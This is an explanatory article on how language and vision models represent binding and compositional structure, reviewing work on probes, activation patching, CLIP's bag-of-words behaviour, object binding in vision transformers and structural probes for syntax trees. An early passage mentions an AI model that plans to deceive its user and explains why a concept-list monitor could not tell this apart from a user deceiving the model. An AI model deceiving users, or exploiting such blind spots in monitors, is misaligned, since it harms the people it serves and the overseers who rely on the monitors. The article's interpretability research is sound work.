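# Variable binding and compositional structure in language models: how far they can be interpreted

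## What is binding, and why does a list of concepts leave it out?

Binding is the representation of which items go together, such as which colour belongs to which shape. A picture of a red square beside a blue circle contains the same four concepts (red, blue, square, circle) as a picture of a blue square beside a red circle, so a list of concepts would be identical for both. Similarly, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" use the same three words but differ in who chases whom. Language also involves more than pairing, because a phrase can sit inside another phrase. Compositional structure is the whole arrangement of parts from which a sentence gets its meaning, including nested phrases.

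Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, usually answer correctly when asked who is doing the chasing, so the information must be somewhere in the network. Interpretability research examines a network's internal numbers to work out what it computes, and many of its methods return a list of the concepts active at a given moment. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where such a list would fail badly. Someone who monitors a model for signs of deception needs to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". Both contain the same concepts, so an alarm that depends on the concepts alone goes off for both or for neither.

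### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. It then processes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

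Part of each layer works on every position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. For token i, an attention head (one of many small units that do this in parallel) computes a weight α for each position j up to and including i, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix W, and adds the weighted results to the vector at i:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W xⱼ

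The weights depend on the text, while W stays the same for every text. In "cats chase dogs", the vector at "dogs" starts out with little more than the word and its position, and a few layers later it can also hold material from "cats" and "chase". Nothing flows the other way in most current models. The vector at "cats" is identical whatever comes after it, so the model has to record the fact that these cats are chasing something at a later token. (BERT, an older model that appears in much of the research on syntax, lets information flow in both directions.)

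### Adding up concepts

The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, state it as a formula. If an activation h encodes the concepts c₁ to cₙ, and e(c) is the vector for concept c, then

h = e(c₁) + e(c₂) + … + e(cₙ)

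*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) uses a weighted version, h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is a concept's direction, with length one, and each a is that concept's strength. Most strengths are zero at any moment, and the directions are nearly perpendicular, so taking the inner product of h with v₁ recovers approximately a₁. Because the directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular, a space can hold more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

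The hypothesis has considerable support. McCoy and colleagues credit it with unifying several popular methods, and they cite an analysis that found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a language model. When the researchers behind that analysis amplified the component, the model's output kept returning to the bridge.

Order is where it breaks down. McCoy and colleagues illustrate the formula with two-number vectors, among them (2.0, −0.3) for "dogs". Let "cats" be (1.5, 0.8) and "chase" be (0.5, 1.0). Then:

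- cats chase dogs: (1.5, 0.8) + (0.5, 1.0) + (2.0, −0.3) = (4.0, 1.5)
- dogs chase cats: (2.0, −0.3) + (0.5, 1.0) + (1.5, 0.8) = (4.0, 1.5)

The coloured shapes have the same problem. If red, blue, square and circle each get one coordinate, both pictures become (1, 1, 1, 1). Using other numbers would not help, because addition ignores order. A more powerful method of analysis could not tell the pictures apart either, because any function applied to the same vector returns the same result. One could try to encode the arrangement in the weights, for example by doubling the strength of the subject, but then a strongly present object and a weakly present subject would look alike.

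Real networks can store the order of a list in a single vector. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of a small network to reverse lists of letters. The first half of the network compresses the list into one vector, and the second half produces the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten copies scored 100% on lists they hadn't been trained on. A plain sum of letter vectors would be the same for Q M Z and Z M Q, so these networks must be storing something other than a plain sum.

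Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simple family of fixes that multiply each item's vector by a matrix for its slot before adding, so that the ordered pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By. Suppose A leaves a vector unchanged and B swaps its two coordinates. With cats as subject and dogs as object, the sum is (1.5, 0.8) + (−0.3, 2.0) = (1.2, 2.8). Reversing the roles gives (2.0, −0.3) + (0.8, 1.5) = (2.8, 1.2). Wattenberg and Viégas note that attention also multiplies vectors by matrices and adds them. Tensor product representations, an older proposal from cognitive science, get a similar effect by using a vector for each role, such as subject or object.

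A transformer has a separate vector for every token, so it keeps the order of the words. But word order is not enough to tell who did what. In "dogs are chased by cats", the dogs come first, but the cats do the chasing. The model also predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so any information the prediction depends on has to reach that vector.

### One concept for every combination

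The obvious fix is to treat each combination as its own concept. A model could have one vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object, or one for red-square and another for blue-square. The formula is unchanged, but the two members of each pair now have different sums.

Giving each pairing its own concept greatly increases the number of concepts. A model that handles 1,000 entities and 1,000 attributes needs 2,000 vectors if it represents them separately. If it uses one vector for every possible pairing, it needs a million, and each new attribute adds another thousand. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, consider the linguistic version, a concept for every word in every grammatical slot it could fill, and judge the number "hopelessly large".

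Needing a million directions does not by itself rule out the repair, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and a large model might well learn a million of them. The repair has a much more serious problem with sentences that have more than one clause. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) gives an example. Suppose "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" is represented by the features John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient, where the agent is the one who acts and the patient is the one acted upon. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" has exactly the same six features, because Mary-patient does not specify whether Mary is loved or hated.

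One can enlarge the features again, to ones such as John-as-agent-of-loving-Mary. The number of features is then of the same order as the number of sentences in the language, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called a "grotesque explosion of primitives". Even then, they noted, "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" and "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary" share all their features.

Nesting clauses quickly increases the number of possible sentences. *Neural blackboard architectures of combinatorial structures in cognition*, by van der Velde and de Kamps, uses the example "The cat that the dog bites chases the mouse". The cat is both bitten and chasing, and the whole phrase "the cat that the dog bites" fills the role of chaser. A toy language with 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs has 1,000 × 100 × 1,000, or a hundred million, sentences of the form noun-verb-noun. If the subject carries one clause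 like "that the dog bites", there are ten trillion. Each further nested clause multiplies the count by another hundred thousand, while the vocabulary stays at 1,100 words. For English, van der Velde and de Kamps cite an estimate of at least 10²⁰ sentences of twenty words or fewer.

Combined concepts also make learning harder, which may be the stronger objection to them. If red-square and blue-square are unrelated vectors, nothing a model learns about one carries over to the other. People can apply what they learn to new combinations. Van der Velde and de Kamps observe that anyone who learns that Dumbledore is the headmaster of Hogwarts immediately understands "Dumbledore chases the mouse", a sentence they have probably never seen.

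### From neuroscience to neural networks

The problem got its name in neuroscience. Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, define it as the question of how the visual system correctly links up the features of complex objects. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to the orientation of an object whatever its colour, and others to colour whatever the shape, so something has to put the two together. Sometimes it goes wrong. People who glimpse a red B and a green C while attending to something else often report a green B and a red C. (Not everyone accepts that vision has a binding problem; Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, defends the idea against a recent denial.)

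Fodor and Pylyshyn turned a related worry into a challenge to neural networks as models of the mind. A speaker who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", whereas someone who has memorised a phrase book might know only one of these sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of understanding systematicity, and argued that it arises because the two thoughts are made of the same parts in different arrangements. Networks of their day had labelled units that excited or inhibited one another, but no unit was literally part of another, so the ability to represent one thought gave no reason to expect the ability to represent the other.

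They conceded that a network could implement a symbol system, since one can build a general-purpose computer out of network units. But they said the symbol system would then explain the thinking, and the network would merely be the hardware. On this argument, their opponents would either fail to explain systematicity or have to concede that the symbol system explains it. Several researchers built networks in reply. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several of these networks and finds it generally unclear whether they meet the challenge.

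In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) restate the issue for modern machine learning. They illustrate it with a network that has units for colour and units for shape. A red apple and a green pear activate the same units as a green apple and a red pear. They divide the problem into segregation (forming entities from raw input), representation (keeping the information about each entity separate) and composition (using the entities to build new inferences and behaviour). Segregation is less pressing for language models than the other two because text arrives already cut into words.

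Greff and colleagues went further and argued that an inability to bind flexibly was the underlying reason neural networks generalised less well than people. This diagnosis has held up less well than their framework, because language models now handle novel sentences with ease, with no special mechanism for binding beyond attention. The open question is now how they do it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training leads ordinary networks to develop something like symbolic structure without having it built in. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that thought needs reusable parts but too pessimistic about where those parts could come from.

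### Probes and patching

Researchers in this field rely mostly on two methods. One is the probe, a small model trained to predict some property from another model's activations. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To look for grammatical roles, researchers would collect activations from thousands of sentences, label each by whether a given noun is the agent or the patient, train the probe on some and test it on the rest.

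A high score shows that the information is there and, for a linear probe, easy to extract, but it is less clear which information the probe has found. In simple English sentences the agent usually comes first, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. Dawlah and colleagues guard against this by building sentences in sets of four, in which the same noun appears as agent and as patient, and in first and in second place. They also test each probe on pairs of nouns absent from its training data. A low score may only mean that the model stores the role in a form that a linear probe cannot extract, so Dawlah and colleagues also try probes that can multiply the numbers in an activation together.

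Even a perfect probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information. Wattenberg and Viégas note that a probe can pick up correlations that don't affect the output, and they cite several reports in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour differed from the best direction for changing it.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Given "Cats chase dogs. The animals doing the chasing are the", the model should continue with "cats". Researchers then run it on the reversed sentence, "Dogs chase cats", and save the activation at one position, such as the full stop. They run the first text again, replace the activation at that position with the saved one, and let the model finish its computation. If the continuation changes to "dogs", something in the saved activation affects the answer.

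It is harder to establish exactly what in an activation affects the output, because a whole activation carries much more than the roles, including which word came last. Researchers therefore often patch only a subspace, a limited set of directions within the activation space. If the output doesn't change, the patched information may still matter, since attention may be fetching the same fact from another token. An edit can also be so large that it breaks the model and would change any output. Dawlah and colleagues, who push activations along a chosen direction rather than patch them, compare every push with equally strong pushes in a random direction and in a direction fitted to a noun that is not in the sentence. An effect counts as evidence about binding only if it is larger than the effects of these comparison pushes.

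### Three tests of recovery

The weakest requirement for saying that someone has recovered compositional structure from a model is that the structure be decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. Dawlah and colleagues found decodable structure in three language models with between 12 and 27 billion parameters. Linear probes on the residual stream identified a noun's role with close to perfect accuracy, even on noun pairs the probes had not been trained on.

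A stronger requirement is that the model's behaviour depend on the structure. McCoy and colleagues took a network that had processed "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and edited its internal representation so that "clever" described the lawyer instead of the doctor. The network then behaved as though the input had been about a clever lawyer.

The third requirement is that the structure be systematic, meaning that it is composed of parts that recombine. McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a network's activations from the words in a sentence and their roles. They excluded every sentence with "scientist" as its subject from the fitting, and the formula still worked for those sentences. This shows that the network's encoding of "scientist" as a subject follows from how it encodes "scientist" in other roles and subjects in general. It does not show that the network could handle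 a combination absent from its training, because its training included sentences with "scientist" as the subject.

A model that stored a million unrelated vectors, one for each pairing of entity and attribute, would pass the first two tests and fail the third. A probe could learn to recognise the vectors, and swapping one for another would change the output. But nobody could work out the vector for a blue square from the vectors for red squares and blue circles, so anyone interpreting the model would have to look up each of the million separately.

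## Do images demand binding as much as language does?

In 2002 the linguist Ray Jackendoff argued that the binding problem is far larger in language than in vision, where researchers first recognised it. The textbook example from vision has a couple of objects, each with a colour and a shape. Jackendoff's example from language is the sentence "The little star's beside a big star". He diagrammed everything it encodes, including its sounds, grammar, meaning and spatial layout. Gayler, who reports the argument in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, counted about 130 elements in the diagram and 160 relations between them. Most sentences are also new to the listener, who has to put all this together in the time it takes to understand them.

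Van der Velde and de Kamps argue that language and vision can differ in kind as well as in size. A visual system can have a dedicated circuit for each direction in which a bar might move, because there are few directions, but no brain could have one for every possible sentence, especially when clauses are nested. A scene with several objects would be a fairer comparison with language than a moving bar, though, and both authors accept that vision has combinatorial structure too.

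Swapping two nouns can also reverse a sentence's meaning while keeping every word, whereas a picture of grass eating a horse would share few pixels with one of a horse eating grass. In a picture of a red square, the redness and the squareness are in the same place, so a network could bind them by checking which features coincide. But in "the square that my sister painted last summer is red", the colour comes eight words after the shape. This argument from location is best treated as a hypothesis, because words have positions too, and an English adjective usually stands right beside its noun.

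There is a good case that images demand binding as much as language does, since any scene with several objects raises the binding problem. Gayler's count compares a full analysis of a sentence with a toy picture, so it understates how much binding pictures need. The image models discussed below cut a photograph into 1,369 patches, which form 936,396 pairs, and the patches in each pair either belong to the same object or don't. A sentence of twenty words has only 190 pairs. These counts exaggerate the difference, though, because assigning each patch to an object settles all the pairs at once. Jackendoff's sentence is hard partly because it has two stars, one little and one big, which a system must not merge into a single little big star. A photograph of two identical cars poses the same difficulty. Jackendoff thought that the problem extends beyond language but is especially prominent there.

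### Classifiers that ignore arrangement

One can measure how much a task demands binding by removing information about how the parts are arranged and seeing how much accuracy a model loses. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built image classifiers called BagNets that cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. A BagNet computes how much evidence each small patch gives for every class, then averages that evidence over the image, so moving the patches around would not change the average.

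The BagNet's five best guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of images when it used patches 33 pixels wide from photographs 224 pixels wide. Patches of 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers, because anglers hold it up for the camera. Brendel and Bethge also tested VGG-16, an ordinary classifier that can use the arrangement of an image's parts, on images they had scrambled while preserving local textures. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled images much harder to recognise. These results show that the task needs little binding between patches, but they are weaker evidence about binding within a patch, because a 33-pixel patch can still contain a beak with its colour and shape together.

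Language models of the same period did something similar with words. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers built on BERT and two of its relatives by taking examples they had answered correctly and shuffling the words of one sentence in each. A model that rejected every scrambled sentence would have kept half of its correct answers. On five of six yes-or-no tasks, the models kept between 75% and 90%. Models trained to spot duplicate questions also kept 87% of their correct answers after swaps of just two nouns, such as changing "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" to "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

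On the sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy on shuffled sentences fell to chance (50.7%). All six tasks used text and the same underlying models, so the difference came from what each task required.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa, a model of the BERT family, on sentences with the words in random order, then fine-tuned it on normal text for each task. It scored on average only 3.3 points lower than a model trained on normal sentences throughout. On PAWS, a paraphrase test whose designers swapped words to catch models that ignore order, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 89.7%. A version with no information about word positions scored 57.2%. The model evidently needed information about word positions, but it could learn how to use it during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that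 either the tests were too easy or people rely on word order less than linguists had assumed.

These are old results about small models, so they can't be assumed to describe current ones. They are still useful for comparing images with text, because the two behaved so alike. A model can do well at naming the main object in a photograph, or judging the mood of a film review, by detecting which parts or words are present, without tracking how they are arranged. That works much less well for predicting the next word, the task on which today's language models train, because the right word often depends on who did what to whom.

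### Matching pictures with captions

Models that handle images and text together allow a closer comparison. The best-known is CLIP, which converts a picture into one vector and a caption into another. Its contrastive training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP and three similar models on attributes, relations and word order, using more than 50,000 test cases. In the attribute tests, a model had to choose between a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and the same caption with its two adjectives swapped. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the models scored near or below chance on relations. One of them, BLIP, gave "the grass is eating the horse"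 a probability of 81%.

But BLIP scored 88% on the attribute tests, so using images did not by itself prevent binding. Yuksekgonul and colleagues blamed the training task. When they shuffled the words in captions, or cut pictures into nine pieces and shuffled those, most models could still match pictures with captions nearly as well as before. If the wrong captions describe unrelated scenes, a model can find the right one just by recognizing that the picture contains a horse and some grass. The researchers therefore added very similar pictures to the training, along with wrong captions made by reordering the right one, so that a list of concepts would no longer be enough. After this training, the model's accuracy on relations rose from 63% to 81%.

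Later work found that CLIP does store the bindings. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear probes to read the colour of a given object from CLIP's vector for a scene with two simple shapes, then tested them on pairings of colour and shape absent from the training scenes. The probes were 96% accurate on image vectors and 100% accurate on text vectors, compared with 12% for guessing. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained CLIP-style encoders to detect which attributes were present without assigning them to objects. Probes on those encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of binding than it seems, though CLIP's scores were clearly higher than the control's.

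When CLIP had to match the same scenes to captions, it chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time. Multiplying the text vectors by a single learned matrix raised this to 95% without changing CLIP. Under the three tests of recovery, the binding was decodable from both images and text, but CLIP hardly used it to match them.

Koishigarina and colleagues then added more objects to the scenes. Probe accuracy stayed above 80% on text vectors but fell from about 90% to about 60% on image vectors. They suggest this is because objects have separate tokens in text, while pixels from different objects overlap in a crowded picture. The result is the opposite of what the argument from location predicts. However, captions such as "red cube and blue sphere" are about the easiest text one could choose, because they put each colour next to its shape and contain no nested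 clauses.

### Do image models know which patches belong together?

CLIP summarises a whole picture in a single vector, but there is usually much more to examine inside the image encoder. Vision transformers cut an image into a grid of patches and process each one as a token, whose vector is updated at every layer. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) asked whether these vectors encode whether two patches belong to the same object, a relation they call IsSameObject.

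Their main probe takes the vectors x and y of two patches and computes

P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices that project each vector into a much smaller space, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. W₂ is W₁ with the signs of some rows flipped, so swapping x and y gives the same answer. Li and colleagues call the probe quadratic because the formula multiplies numbers from one patch by numbers from the other. They trained it on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with the outline of each object marked.

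On DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained without labels, the probe was 90.2% accurate at its best layer. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would already score 72.6%. The gain over that baseline varied a lot with how a model had learned:

| Model | Training task | Accuracy | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | produce consistent outputs for altered views of an image | 90.2% | 17.6 |
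| Supervised ViT-L | name the main object | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | match images with captions | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE ViT-L | fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 3.7 |

All four are large vision transformers, yet their gains differ nearly fivefold. Differences in training data may account for some of this variation, but it is strong evidence that binding depends on more than whether a model works with images or language.

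Li and colleagues compared the quadratic probe with several others. One assigned each patch to a class, such as car or tree, and checked whether the classes matched. Another assigned each patch to a numbered object. Both did worse than the quadratic probe from the middle layers onward, which suggests that the model does more than recognise what kind of object a patch shows. A version of the quadratic probe that could multiply only matching coordinates also did worse, so the information is spread across many dimensions.

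A linear probe did worse too, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's representation is quadratic. This inference is weak because their linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores, and no such sum can express sameness. If two patches of a car together exceed the threshold, and so do two patches of a boat, then the average car patch and the average boat patch must also exceed it together, though they belong to different objects. The linear probe would therefore fail however well the model's representation separated objects.

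They also built an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe could distinguish all the objects, even the identical cars. In later layers, it increasingly grouped the red cars together. Li and colleagues suggest that the network first uses position to separate similar-looking objects, then discards it and represents the kind of object each patch shows.

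To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues isolated the part of each activation that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image. A segmentation system built on DINOv2 then scored 28.2% at outlining individual objects, down from 35.1%. DINOv2's error on its own training task rose from 0.618 to 0.675, which is stronger evidence because that task involves no added component. The probe's scores also correlated with the model's attention weights in the middle layers, but only at about 0.16 to 0.20. They do not claim to have shown that binding causes good performance on other tasks.

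An accuracy of 90% could also come from linking nearby patches, since two random patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a probe links two patches of the same object at increasing distances. He trained the probe on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs and compared objects of similar size, so that large objects would not distort the result.

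In DINOv3-Large, the successor to DINOv2, the average probability for patches less than three steps apart on the grid was 0.74. For the largest objects it fell to 0.50 at distances of 22 to 32 steps, where the probe is effectively undecided. Singal found that the decline follows

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the signal fades, a is the size of the part that fades, and c is the level that remains. On COCO, a second collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 and c about 0.43, so the fading part halves roughly every four patches. CLIP gave a similar curve. In MAE the signal was close to chance to begin with.

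The decline appeared with three kinds of probe, although its size varied from 0.19 to 0.44. In a separate comparison by object size, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of same-object pairs in the smallest objects and 61.6% in the largest. Singal does not settle what causes the decline, but he expects some because neighbouring patches look alike, and he puts more weight on the level that remains. That level seems to reflect what kind of object a patch shows. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even after he matched the pairs for distance or size. Comparing the vectors' similarity alone gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points.

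This gives the argument from location some support. Image models do seem to get part of their binding easily, from nearness. Nearness also helps in text when an adjective stands beside its noun. It has much the same limit in both, because parts that belong together can be far apart. Nearness doesn't connect the two ends of a long train in an image, or "cat" with "chases" in "The cat that the dog bites chases the mouse".

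IsSameObject is also a much simpler relation than the ones in a sentence. It is symmetric, whereas "chases" is not, and it does not record nesting. Singal found that the probe linked a part of a mug, such as its handle, with the rest of the mug as readily as it linked two patches of the mug, which leaves open whether the model represents the part as belonging to the whole. Pictures contain asymmetric relations (a dog behind a tree) and parts within parts, but these experiments did not test for them.

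### When pictures improve binding in text

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found in a workshop paper, *Seeing to Generalize*, that extra training on images greatly improved binding in text. If text forced models to bind more strictly than images do, the extra training should have done little. They trained a small transformer on a text puzzle that lists coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, then assigns an item to each shape and asks which item goes with red. Without the image training, the model was always right on lists of up to eight shapes, the lengths it was trained on, but averaged 37.2% on longer lists.

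They then continued training with pictures in place of the opening list, and after that with a mixture of one-fifth pictures and four-fifths text. No training example contained more than eight objects, but the model's accuracy on the longer text-only lists rose to 69.5%.

Pictures take up many more tokens than short lists, so training on longer inputs could explain the gain. Buzeta and colleagues tested this by inserting filler tokens into the text, which raised the text-only model to 57.5%. Filler and pictures together gave 83.6%. Training on longer inputs therefore accounts for part of the improvement, but the pictures also contributed.

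Activation patching indicated that the text-only model had relied on a shortcut, finding the answer by an item's place in the list, while the model trained on pictures matched items by their content. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that this happened because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, which makes its place useless for finding the answer, but they did not test this hypothesis separately.

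They found a similar pattern in Qwen, a family of released language models that also come in versions trained on images. On a comparable text puzzle about people, cities and foods, the image-trained version of Qwen3 averaged 63.5% and the text-only version 48.2%. For Qwen2, the difference was only 0.2 points. Released models can differ in more than their exposure to images, so the small transformer is stronger evidence.

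In this puzzle, pictures required stricter binding than text did because the lists were regular enough for a model to succeed by counting. Ordinary prose is much less regular, and Buzeta and colleagues suspect that this already pushes large language models partway towards matching by content. However, none of their lists contained a clause inside another clause, and such nesting gives the strongest reason to think that language requires strict binding.

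## Can a sentence's grammatical tree be read from a model's activations?

In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the noun beside "rust" is "cabinet", but it is the keys that rust. Linguists record this with a dependency tree, in which every word except one hangs from the word it depends on. The exception is the root, usually the main verb. The tree for this sentence is:

- rust
  - keys (the subject of "rust")
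    - The
    - cabinet
      - to
      - the

A phrase nested inside another phrase is a branch of a larger branch in the tree. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Keys" is four words from "rust" in the sentence but only one link away in the tree. "Cabinet" is next to "rust" in the sentence but two links away in the tree, because the path runs through "keys".

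This information is useful to a language model, which has to predict "rust" and not "rusts" because "keys" is plural. In a blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, John Hewitt gives an example where the structure affects more than the verb's form. "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the words "the store was out of food". A model that linked "was" to "store" would predict the wrong next sentence, perhaps one in which the chef goes looking for another store.

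Grammarians disagree about some links. The tree above follows Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme. An older scheme makes "cabinet" depend on "to" and "to" depend on "keys", which puts "cabinet" three steps from "rust". The scores below therefore measure agreement with a particular scheme.

### The structural probe

Language models see no trees in training, only text. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the vectors of a sentence's words nonetheless sit at distances that match its tree. A model stores much besides grammar, so they expected the match to appear only in part of the activation space. Their probe is a matrix B, the same for every sentence, that picks out this part. For words i and j with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, the predicted tree distance is

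d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

In words: subtract one activation from the other, multiply by B, square each number in the result and add up the squares.

To find B, Hewitt and Manning used newspaper sentences with annotated trees. If T(i, j) is the true tree distance and n is the number of words in a sentence, training adjusts B to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ over sentences (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ |T(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

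Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating. The language model itself doesn't change.

On a new sentence, the probe gives a distance for every pair of words. The researchers turn these distances into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total length. One way to build it is to start from any word and keep adding the shortest link between a connected word and an unconnected one. Only the ranking of the distances affects which tree results.

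Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe, with its own matrix B, to make the squared length ‖Bh‖² of each word's transformed vector match the word's depth, its number of steps from the root. "Rust" has depth 0, "keys" 1 and "cabinet" 2. Of two linked words, the deeper one depends on the other.

### Why squared distance suits a tree

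Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones, but they left the reason open. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) explained that ordinary distances cannot match the distances in a branching tree. "Keys" is one step from "The", "cabinet" and "rust", which are two steps from one another. For ordinary distances to match these, "keys" would have to lie exactly halfway along the straight line from "The" to "rust", and also halfway along the line from "The" to "cabinet". That would put "rust" and "cabinet" at the same point, when they should be two units apart.

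Squared distance has no such problem. Give each link in the tree its own vector of length one, perpendicular to all the others. Put the root at zero, and put every other word at the sum of the vectors on its path from the root. With e₁ for the link from "rust" to "keys", e₂ for "keys" to "The", e₃ for "keys" to "cabinet", and e₄ and e₅ for the links from "cabinet" to "to" and "the", the positions are:

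- rust: 0
- keys: e₁
- The: e₁ + e₂
- cabinet: e₁ + e₃
- to: e₁ + e₃ + e₄
- the: e₁ + e₃ + e₅

Subtracting one word's position from another's cancels the part of the path that the two words share, leaving one vector, with a plus or minus sign, for each link between them. By Pythagoras' theorem, a sum of k perpendicular unit vectors has squared length k, so the squared distance between two words equals the number of steps between them. "Keys" minus "rust" is e₁, with squared length 1. "Cabinet" minus "rust" is e₁ + e₃, with squared length 2. The first "The" minus "to" is e₂ − e₃ − e₄, with squared length 3, which matches the three-step path from "The" through "keys" and "cabinet" to "to". Of the fifteen pairs of words, only the five true links have squared distance 1, so the minimum spanning tree consists of those five links. The squared length of each word's position is also its depth in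 the tree.

The construction works for any tree, and a tree of n words needs n − 1 dimensions. Coenen and colleagues point out that a network could approximate it by placing each word at a random offset from its parent in the tree, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

The positions are still sums of vectors, as in the linear representation hypothesis, but each term stands for a link in the tree instead of a concept. The tree is encoded in the differences between vectors at separate tokens, so a method that lists what is active at one token at a time could miss it entirely.

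BERT only approximates this ideal. Coenen and colleagues measured the average squared length of each kind of link in BERT-large and found values from about 1.2 to 2.5, where the ideal is 1. Prepositions were also closer than expected to words they relate to.

### The first scores

Hewitt and Manning tested two sizes of BERT and an older network, ELMo, that reads text word by word in both directions. They compared the results with several baselines that should not contain trees:

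| What the tree came from | Links recovered | Root identified |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| ELMo's word vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| Averages of ELMo's word vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| A chain linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
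| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |

Simple baselines already recover much of the tree. Linking every word to its neighbour recovers almost half the links in English newspaper text, and a probe can find the root in over half the sentences from the words alone, presumably because most roots are verbs. The most informative baseline is the untrained layer, which mixes information between words at random. The probe did noticeably better on it than linking neighbours did, but 17 points worse than on ELMo's trained layer. Training therefore added something that a probe could not get from an arbitrary mixture of the words.

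The trees also took up few dimensions. BERT-large's activations have 1,024, but accuracy stopped rising once B mapped the activations to 64 or 128. Coenen and colleagues found traces of the same trees in BERT's attention weights. A linear probe given only these weights could tell whether a grammatical link joined two words 85.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* that the probe trains on the same annotated trees as an ordinary parser, converted into tables of distances. Some of its success could therefore come from grammar that the probe itself has learned. Later researchers examined this possibility with control tasks and nonsense words.

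White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether a matrix was too simple a tool. They kept B but passed the distance through a curve:

d(i, j)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is a constant. On the last layer of a multilingual BERT, this version recovered more links in all six languages they tried. English rose from 58.0% to 62.8% and Tamil from 48.5% to 57.0%. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and noted that the formula resembles the one for attention weights.

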